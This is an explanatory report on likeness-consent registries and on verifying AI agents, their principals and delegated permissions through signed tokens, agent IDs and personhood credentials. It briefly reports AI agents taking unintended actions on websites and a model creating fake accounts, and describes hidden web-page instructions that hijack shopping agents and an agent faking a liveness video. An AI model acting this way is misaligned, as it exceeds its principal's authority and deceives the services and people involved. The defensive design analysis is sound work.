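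Whichever rule applies, most people will probably never register. Imagine 1,000 requests for replicas of different people, 800 of whom would refuse if anyone asked them and 200 of whom would agree. If the same share of each group registers, and every lookup finds the right person, the results are:

| Share registered | Opt-out: unwanted replicas made | Opt-in: welcome replicas refused |
|---|---|---|
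| 1% | 792 | 198 |
| 50% | 400 | 100 |
| 90% | 80 | 20 |

Opt-out produces more errors here because most people would refuse, which is only an assumption. More importantly, opt-out errors harm the person copied, who may not know about the replica, while opt-in errors affect the company or customer, who can ask the person to register. Failed lookups widen the gap between the two error counts. If 90% of people registered but the software found only half of them, opt-out would allow 440 unwanted replicas and opt-in would refuse 110 welcome ones.

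Opt-out is easiest to justify where permission is hard to get and the use does little harm, as in satire of a politician. For sexual images, the EU's ban already rules out opt-out, because it requires explicit consent and a missing registry entry isn't consent. Even an "allowed" setting would probably be too general, as is a spoken consent that mentions only "an avatar".

Venable warns that, under either design, studios and distributors could make work depend on broad AI permissions, so that "allowed with terms" becomes a standard concession in contracts. Claire's public entry would then record what her employer wanted.

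### One registry or many records

A central registry gives companies one place to look, but its operator may learn whom they ask about. A query about a little-known actress could reveal that a studio plans to replace her. Companies could avoid this by downloading the whole list, but then anyone with a copy could see everybody on it. Less information is exposed when there is no central list and companies hold the signed records they use. For example, the nursing school shows Claire's record to a website that asks for it, and nobody else needs to see it.

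Separate records work only under opt-in, however. The school wants to use Claire's likeness, so it has a reason to produce her permission. If the law instead allows replicas of anyone who hasn't objected, a man who makes an unwanted replica of her has no reason to produce her refusal, so objections have to be recorded where companies can search them.

| Design | Who suffers if a lookup fails | What can leak |
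|---|---|---|
| Central opt-out registry | The person copied | Who objects, and whom companies ask about |
| Central opt-in registry | The company, until it finds the entry | Who licenses their likeness, and whom companies ask about |
| Signed records held by companies | The company, if it has lost the record | The record's contents, to whoever checks it |
| Registry indexed by face | The person copied, or a stranger who shares her index value | Whether the person in a photograph has registered |

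Competing systems would make an opt-out harder to use. Venable already counts at least five other schemes for telling AI companies what they may do with content. If three registries each held some people's refusals, a company would have to search all three, and a person who wanted protection would have to join the one that companies checked.

Separate records still need a shared way to announce withdrawals, because the school could keep showing a record that Claire has canceled. A companion to the W3C's credential standard does this with a published list in which each credential has one position, marked valid or revoked. A website downloads the whole list, which has at least 131,072 positions, so the list's host can't tell which credential the website is checking. The list can be public without exposing Claire because it doesn't contain her name or face.

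## Verifying AI agents and the people behind them

Claire's consent record shows what a nursing school may do with her face. An AI agent that shops or fills in forms for someone needs similar evidence of what that person has authorized. A website can't check the agent as a bank checks a customer, because software has no body to compare with a document. It has no birth date either, and one person can run a thousand copies of it at once. More useful questions are:

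- Which software is this?
- Who operates it?
- Who is its principal, the person or organization it acts for?
- What has the principal allowed it to do?
- Does that permission still apply?

Payment companies call this "know your agent", after "know your customer". Gordon (2026), in *'Know your agent'*, reported that Visa and Mastercard are working on it with Ant International, the global payments arm of the Chinese company Ant Group.

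### Identifying one copy of a program

A website learns little from the name of an agent's model, because millions of people may use the same one. One person's agent may also start misbehaving after it reads malicious instructions on a web page, while every other copy works normally. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes giving an ID to each instance, which roughly means a single chat session. The paper compares this ID to the tail number that identifies a particular Boeing 747.

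An AI agent's ID would combine a unique identifier with other information, such as the company running the agent, its test results, past incidents, and any other agents it has created. Suppose an agent malfunctions and starts spamming discussion forums. Each forum can already block it, but it can move on to the next one. If every forum saw the same ID, they could all report the agent to the company running it, which could shut it down.

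An attacker could alter an agent's ID on its way to a website, forge one in a company's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Encryption and digital signatures can prevent the first two attacks. Preventing the third requires linking the ID to each thing the agent sends. Even then, the information in the ID could be wrong. Chan and colleagues point out that OpenAI released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the model's safety document.

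When people run agents on their own computers, there is no company to issue the agents IDs. Chan and colleagues suggest that an automated service could do this, like the one that gives websites free security certificates. The service could show that two requests came from the same agent, but not necessarily who owned the agent.

### One purchase, step by step

Omar, who is 34 and lives in the United States, wants his agent to buy a bottle of whiskey for his father by Friday for no more than $60. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a way for him to give the agent checkable authority. If a shop combined their design with signed web requests, the purchase would work like this:

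1. Omar logs in to an identity provider, such as Google, which vouches for him to other sites through OpenID Connect, a login standard from the OpenID Foundation. The provider issues an ID token, a signed statement about him. An ordinary login doesn't establish his age, so he also needs proof that he is at least 21.
2. He registers the agent with the provider. An agent-ID token describes the software, including its identifier and perhaps its known limitations.
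3. He signs a delegation token that contains hashes of the other two tokens, so nobody can attach it to a different person or agent. It permits one bottle of spirits for up to $60, expires on Friday night, and gives an address where a shop can check whether he has withdrawn it.
4. The agent finds a bottle for $54 and sends the shop a signed order with the tokens.
5. The shop checks the signatures and the proof of age, compares the order with the limits, and looks up whether Omar has withdrawn his permission.
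6. The shop charges him and logs the order, so that he can later see which agent bought the bottle and under which permission.

The table shows how the shop should respond to this order and to four others.

| Order | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One bottle for $54 on Thursday | Accept | It is within Omar's limits |
| Two bottles for $108 on Thursday | Refuse | He allowed one bottle and $60 |
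| One bottle for $54 on Saturday | Refuse | The permission has expired |
| One bottle for $54, an hour after Omar withdrew permission | Refuse | The shop will notice only if it checks the current status |
| A copy of the first order | Refuse | The signatures are still valid, so the shop has to remember that Omar's agent has already used the permission |

Google's Agent Payments Protocol ties the user's approval to one transaction by including a hash of the transaction's contents in a signed "mandate", according to *Provable Authority* (2026). Researchers have proposed an addition that would let each mandate work only once, which would stop a copied order from going through.

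None of this shows who will drink the whiskey. Omar's 16-year-old daughter could open the door when the bottle arrives, so the courier still has to check the age of whoever takes it. Chan and colleagues make a similar point about agents' IDs, which people could lend to others just as adults sometimes buy alcohol for minors.

### From instructions to limits

Omar would probably ask his agent for "something nice for Dad, not too expensive", but a shop can't check an order against that. South and colleagues suggest that an AI model translate such instructions into precise rules, which the user reviews and ordinary software enforces. In their example, a user lets an agent work on one project's folders but not on any financial folders. The model writes rules that list the folders the agent may open and block the financial ones.

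The rules still apply if somebody tricks the agent. A website might contain hidden instructions for shopping agents to buy its most expensive bottle, but Omar's agent couldn't spend more than $60. It could still buy a bad bottle within that limit.

This approach works better for things that software can count or list, such as folders, shops and sums of money, than for open-ended tasks. Users may also miss a mistake in the translation, especially if the rules are long. The agent could ask for approval when it is unsure, but people who receive many such requests tend to approve them without reading them.

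A token can also describe what an agent cannot do. South and colleagues imagine a doctor whose agent can only read text. The agent recommends a diagnosis without using a specialist's video assessment, and the doctor overlooks its standard warning that it did not use all the information. If a token had listed the limitation, the hospital's system could have prompted a person to watch the video.

### Which schemes are in use

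The most widely used of these technologies, Web Bot Auth, can show which service sent a request. Websites used to identify a program by the name it gave, which any other program can copy, or by its network address, which may change hands. Under Web Bot Auth, the company behind an agent publishes a public key on its own website and signs each request with the matching private key.

Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, proposed the method in May 2025 and now checks these signatures across its network, according to Rijo (2026) in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and Amazon's service for running agents both sign their requests. Google signs only some requests and calls its version experimental. Meta began signing some requests from its Muse agent in October, but Rijo (2026), in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*, found that few carried a signature.

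According to the draft standard *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a signature shows that the sender holds a key published at a certain web address, but not that the agent is harmless or that anyone authorized the request. The sender can also abandon the address and start again at another. The charter of the IETF's *Web Bot Auth* working group excludes authenticating the agent's user, so a shop that receives a signed request from ChatGPT's agent still doesn't know which user sent it.

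The signature must cover the website's domain, but it doesn't have to cover the contents of the order. If the agent signs only the domain, someone who obtains the signature could attach it to a different order at the same shop until it expires. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours, while Cloudflare suggests about a minute. If someone steals the private key, the company can only remove the matching public key from its website, and other sites will accept signatures made with the stolen key until they update their copies.

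Visa and Mastercard have built schemes for purchases by AI agents on the same technology. In September 2026 they began working with Ant International on a shared framework for recognizing trusted agents, though each company will keep its own approval and risk procedures, according to The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026).

The Know Your Agent Operating System (KYA-OS) covers more of the questions by requiring proof of the agent's identity, the user's identity and the delegation. Keisner and Hobbs, in *Why We Brought KYA-OS (formerly MCP-I) to DIF*, compare the delegation to a power of attorney, which lets a lawyer complete a house sale with a company that has never met them. Their employer, Vouched, which sells identity checks, donated the specification to the Decentralized Identity Foundation in March 2026. KYA-OS requires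 support for withdrawing a delegation only from the second of its three levels, so a shop can't assume that every KYA-OS agent offers it.

| Scheme | What it can show | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Which web address published the key that signed a request | In use; the IETF is still drafting the standard |
| Visa and Mastercard schemes | That a payment network recognizes the agent | In use for some payments; shared framework under development |
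| Google's Agent Payments Protocol | That a user approved a particular transaction | Published |
| KYA-OS | The agent, its user and the delegation | Under development, with early demonstrations of purchases |
| NIST's work on agent identity | How organizations should identify agents and control their access | Concept paper from February 2026 |

The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* describes the demonstrations but does not say how many shops accept KYA-OS. According to Tome (2026), in *Why We Need ‘Know Your Agent’ Standards Now*, NIST's paper asks organizations to treat agents like any other identity in their systems. A TinyFish newsletter reported that NIST was still reviewing comments on the paper in mid-2026. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) concluded that it was too early to know whether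 such frameworks would work at scale, and there still seems to be little public evidence.

### Personhood credentials

Some sites don't need to know who Omar is. An online marketplace may only want to know that a real person is responsible for his agent and isn't also behind 500 others bidding on the same item.

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a way for people to show online that they are real without revealing their names. An issuer, such as a government, gives each person at most one credential. The issuer and the websites that accept the credential cannot trace a person's use of it across sites, even if they cooperate.

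Omar could enroll by showing his passport, which he had to obtain partly in person. His phone would then store a secret. When he opened an account, the phone would prove that it held a valid credential without revealing which one, and would give the site a pseudonym, typically computed from the secret and the site's name. He would get the same pseudonym each time he returned, so the site could refuse him a second account or keep him out after a suspension. Other sites would see different pseudonyms.

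If Omar linked his agents to the credential, a marketplace could see that several of them had the same principal. This would help against a seller whose agents bid on his own item to raise the price. If one of Omar's agents caused harm and he failed to deal with it, the marketplace could suspend him and all his agents. But a victim who wanted to sue would need his name, which the credential doesn't provide.

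The limit applies separately to each issuer, so a person can hold several credentials. If a site accepted five issuers and allowed three accounts per credential, one person could have up to 15 accounts. That is too many for a fair vote, but the cap could still stop someone from operating thousands of fake users.

Adler and colleagues based their case on the belief that AI couldn't appear in person or break strong cryptography. The assumption about cryptography needs regular review, since issuers would have to replace any method that became breakable.

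World ID, from Sam Altman's company Tools for Humanity, is the best-known existing scheme. It scans people's irises with a special camera. Adler and colleagues report that the project, then called Worldcoin, announced six million sign-ups in July 2024, while Proof of Humanity, a similar system, had about 17,000 members in 2022. They did not assess whether either system met their definition. By February 2026, Tools for Humanity was working with major consumer brands to promote World ID as a "proof of human", according to PYMNTS's *Agentic Commerce Pushes ‘Know Your Human’ Into Verification Processes*. Altman also runs OpenAI, which makes the kind of agents that World ID is meant to tell from people.

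### Objections to personhood credentials

Many people don't want to give a company their biometric data. Some governments have restricted Worldcoin's data collection, although some of them later lifted the restrictions. Adler and colleagues reply that a credential doesn't have to use biometrics, since a government could give one to everyone with a tax number.

An issuer that does use biometrics has to compare each new applicant with everyone already enrolled, which creates the same problem as searching for a face in a large gallery. With six million people enrolled and a false match rate of one in a billion, about 0.6% of new applicants would match a stranger, and the issuer might wrongly refuse them as duplicates. At a rate of one in a million, it would refuse nearly everyone.

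Credentials based on government documents would exclude people without those documents. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that 850 million people have no official ID. They suggest offering several kinds of issuer and not requiring a credential for a site's basic service. This would reduce the harm, but others might still ignore people without a credential or take them for bots.

People could also sell or lend their credentials. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", in which people pass the check and then hand their accounts to AI systems, if sites don't limit how often each credential can be used. They recommend such limits, along with credentials that expire or require regular checks. A person could still sell their credential, but someone who wanted 1,000 accounts on a site that allowed one per person would need 1,000 willing sellers. Frequent checks would also inconvenience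 honest users, especially those who struggle with technology.

The objection about issuers' power is harder to answer. A hostile government could refuse credentials to dissidents, and a dishonest issuer could create credentials for people who don't exist. Outside audits and a choice of issuers would help, but a dissident would still depend on which issuers a website accepted, and each additional issuer would let everyone open more accounts. A site therefore has to decide how many fake users it can tolerate to avoid depending on a single issuer.

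### Failures that valid signatures can't prevent

Suppose a fraudster opens an account with an identity provider under a synthetic identity, then delegates authority to an agent, which places an order with a shop. Every signature is valid, the order is within the limits, and nobody has withdrawn permission, but the principal doesn't exist. As with age credentials, a fraudster who deceives the issuer once can use the result many times, in this case for any number of agents.

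Agents can also pass work to other agents. Chan and colleagues describe a user who tells an agent to run a phone scam. The agent creates several sub-agents, perhaps with different AI companies, and each one calls victims. If every sub-agent's ID includes a link to the agent that created it, investigators can follow the links back to the user. The user could avoid this by choosing companies that don't issue IDs, unless the phone company refuses calls from agents without them. Chan and colleagues admit that investigators could probably trace the calls through network addresses anyway, so the IDs might mainly make tracing faster.

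Cryptography can ensure that an agent never passes on more authority than it has, according to the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026). But if Omar's agent gave its $60 limit to each of three sub-agents, they could spend $180 together, even though none would have more authority than the original. *Provable Authority* proposes setting aside part of a shared total before each transaction, and only then issuing a single-use credential.

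Withdrawing permission is complicated when agents share helpers. Suppose Omar and his sister use the same delivery agent. If Omar withdraws his permission, the agent should lose access to his orders but continue to handle hers. VERA, one of the systems in the survey, treats delegations as a network and lets a shared agent keep its access as long as at least one independent chain of permission remains valid.

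Websites that block every agent that identifies itself give users a reason to choose agents that pretend to be people. Daodu (2026) reported in *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* that Amazon and JPMorgan have been blocking agents that can already pay with cryptocurrency. Amazon also requires its sellers' software agents to identify themselves and to stop when asked, according to Tome. Chan and colleagues suggest that sites let identified agents skip the puzzles meant to keep out bots, and slow down unidentified ones without banning them.

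That would help with honest users, but an agent may also do things nobody asked it to do. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. The same month, the UK AI Security Institute described a model that had made fake accounts.

Signed requests would have made it easier for the affected sites to identify whom to contact, but would not have prevented the actions. A personhood check might have stopped the fake accounts if the model couldn't use anyone's credential. Companies may also overestimate how well they can detect agents without such checks. In a survey of 350 firms by PYMNTS and Trulioo, which sells identity checks, 96.3% were confident they could detect harmful bots, but 58.6% said they struggled with fraud involving bots.

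### Can an agent prove its user's age?

Omar's agent can present an age credential that an issuer gave to Omar. This proves that he is an adult, which may be enough if the law only concerns the buyer. It doesn't prove that the person viewing a pornography site is an adult, a weakness it shares with any age credential that someone else can use. If a family shares an assistant that holds the father's credential, the assistant would need to recognize who was speaking, and his daughter might be able to imitate his voice.

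South and colleagues discuss agents that use social media in countries with an age limit, such as Australia. A platform could let an agent in if it acts for a verified user, for example to look up a friend's details for an email. The platform would know that the user was old enough, but not whether the agent was passing posts to a child. It could reduce this risk by letting the agent retrieve contact details but not videos.

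### Can an agent accept terms?

An agent can often bind its principal to a contract. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have adopted, recognizes that automated processes can help form agreements. It also gives some protection to a person who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if the system offers no reasonable way to correct the mistake.

Agency law traditionally concerns people who act for other people. A principal can be responsible for something an agent did without permission if a reasonable outsider would have thought the agent had permission. Courts haven't settled how this applies to AI agents, but a checkable delegation would leave less room for argument. A shop that had seen Omar's $60 limit couldn't reasonably claim to have thought his agent was allowed to spend $600.

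Companies are unlikely to escape responsibility by blaming their software. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for wrong information from its website's chatbot, but a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible. That case concerned a company's own chatbot, so it doesn't settle whether Omar would be responsible if a malicious website tricked his agent into accepting a contract.

For terms of service, Omar could let the agent accept ordinary conditions of sale but require his approval for subscriptions or any sharing of his data. An agent might even protect him better than he would himself, since it could read conditions he would skip. But a shop can't easily check whether its own contract counts as "ordinary conditions of sale", so Omar and the shop could disagree about what the agent was allowed to accept.

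### Can an agent sign a likeness release?

Claire's agent could put a valid digital signature on a release without her consent, because signing only requires access to a key. Suppose she told it to accept modeling offers above $500, and it signed a release for a nude replica. Under EU rules, consent to sexual images must be explicit and specific, so she would have a strong argument that a general instruction about fees didn't cover the replica.

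Services that make replicas usually require a live recording of the person, which an agent can't provide. If the agent submitted a generated video of Claire reading the passcode, it would be deceiving the service, even if she had approved the replica. An agent also can't stand in for the lawyer or union that California's rule on vague replica clauses requires.

An agent could still help Claire manage requests by refusing those outside her terms, gathering the rest for her to review, and sending notices when she withdraws consent. If it wrongly refused an offer, she would usually lose a fee, but if it wrongly accepted one, a replica of her could spread online before she noticed. It would be sensible, then, to let the agent refuse requests by itself but require Claire to approve each new kind of use.

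### Delegations and consent records

Omar's delegation and Claire's consent record have almost the same parts.

| Part | Claire's consent record | Omar's delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs | The person whose likeness it is | The principal |
| Who receives permission | The nursing school | The agent |
| What they may do | Make training videos for nurses | Buy one bottle for up to $60 |
| When it ends | 31 December 2028, or when she withdraws | Friday night, or when he withdraws |
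| What happens if it is too broad | The school can show her in ways she didn't expect | The agent can commit him to things he didn't expect |

A delegation to an AI agent and a consent record both let an outsider trace an act to a person who can answer for it, if the identity check was sound. When that person withdraws, the delegation mainly needs to stop new acts quickly, while the consent record also has to cover videos already in circulation.

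PYMNTS points out that an agent may have a valid login and payment token but carry out an instruction that the person it acts for didn't fully understand. The article describes a further check, "know your human", which would include confirming that consent was informed, but it doesn't explain how a company could confirm this.

One method would be to test the person on examples before they sign. The nursing school could show Claire descriptions of three videos and ask which ones her record allows. Omar's software could ask him whether his agent may buy two bottles for $30 each. A wrong answer would reveal a misunderstanding while it was still easy to correct. Most people would find such questions tiresome for a bottle of whiskey, so it would make sense to save them for decisions that have serious consequences or are hard to reverse. The questions would not help someone acting under threat,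 who could answer them all correctly.
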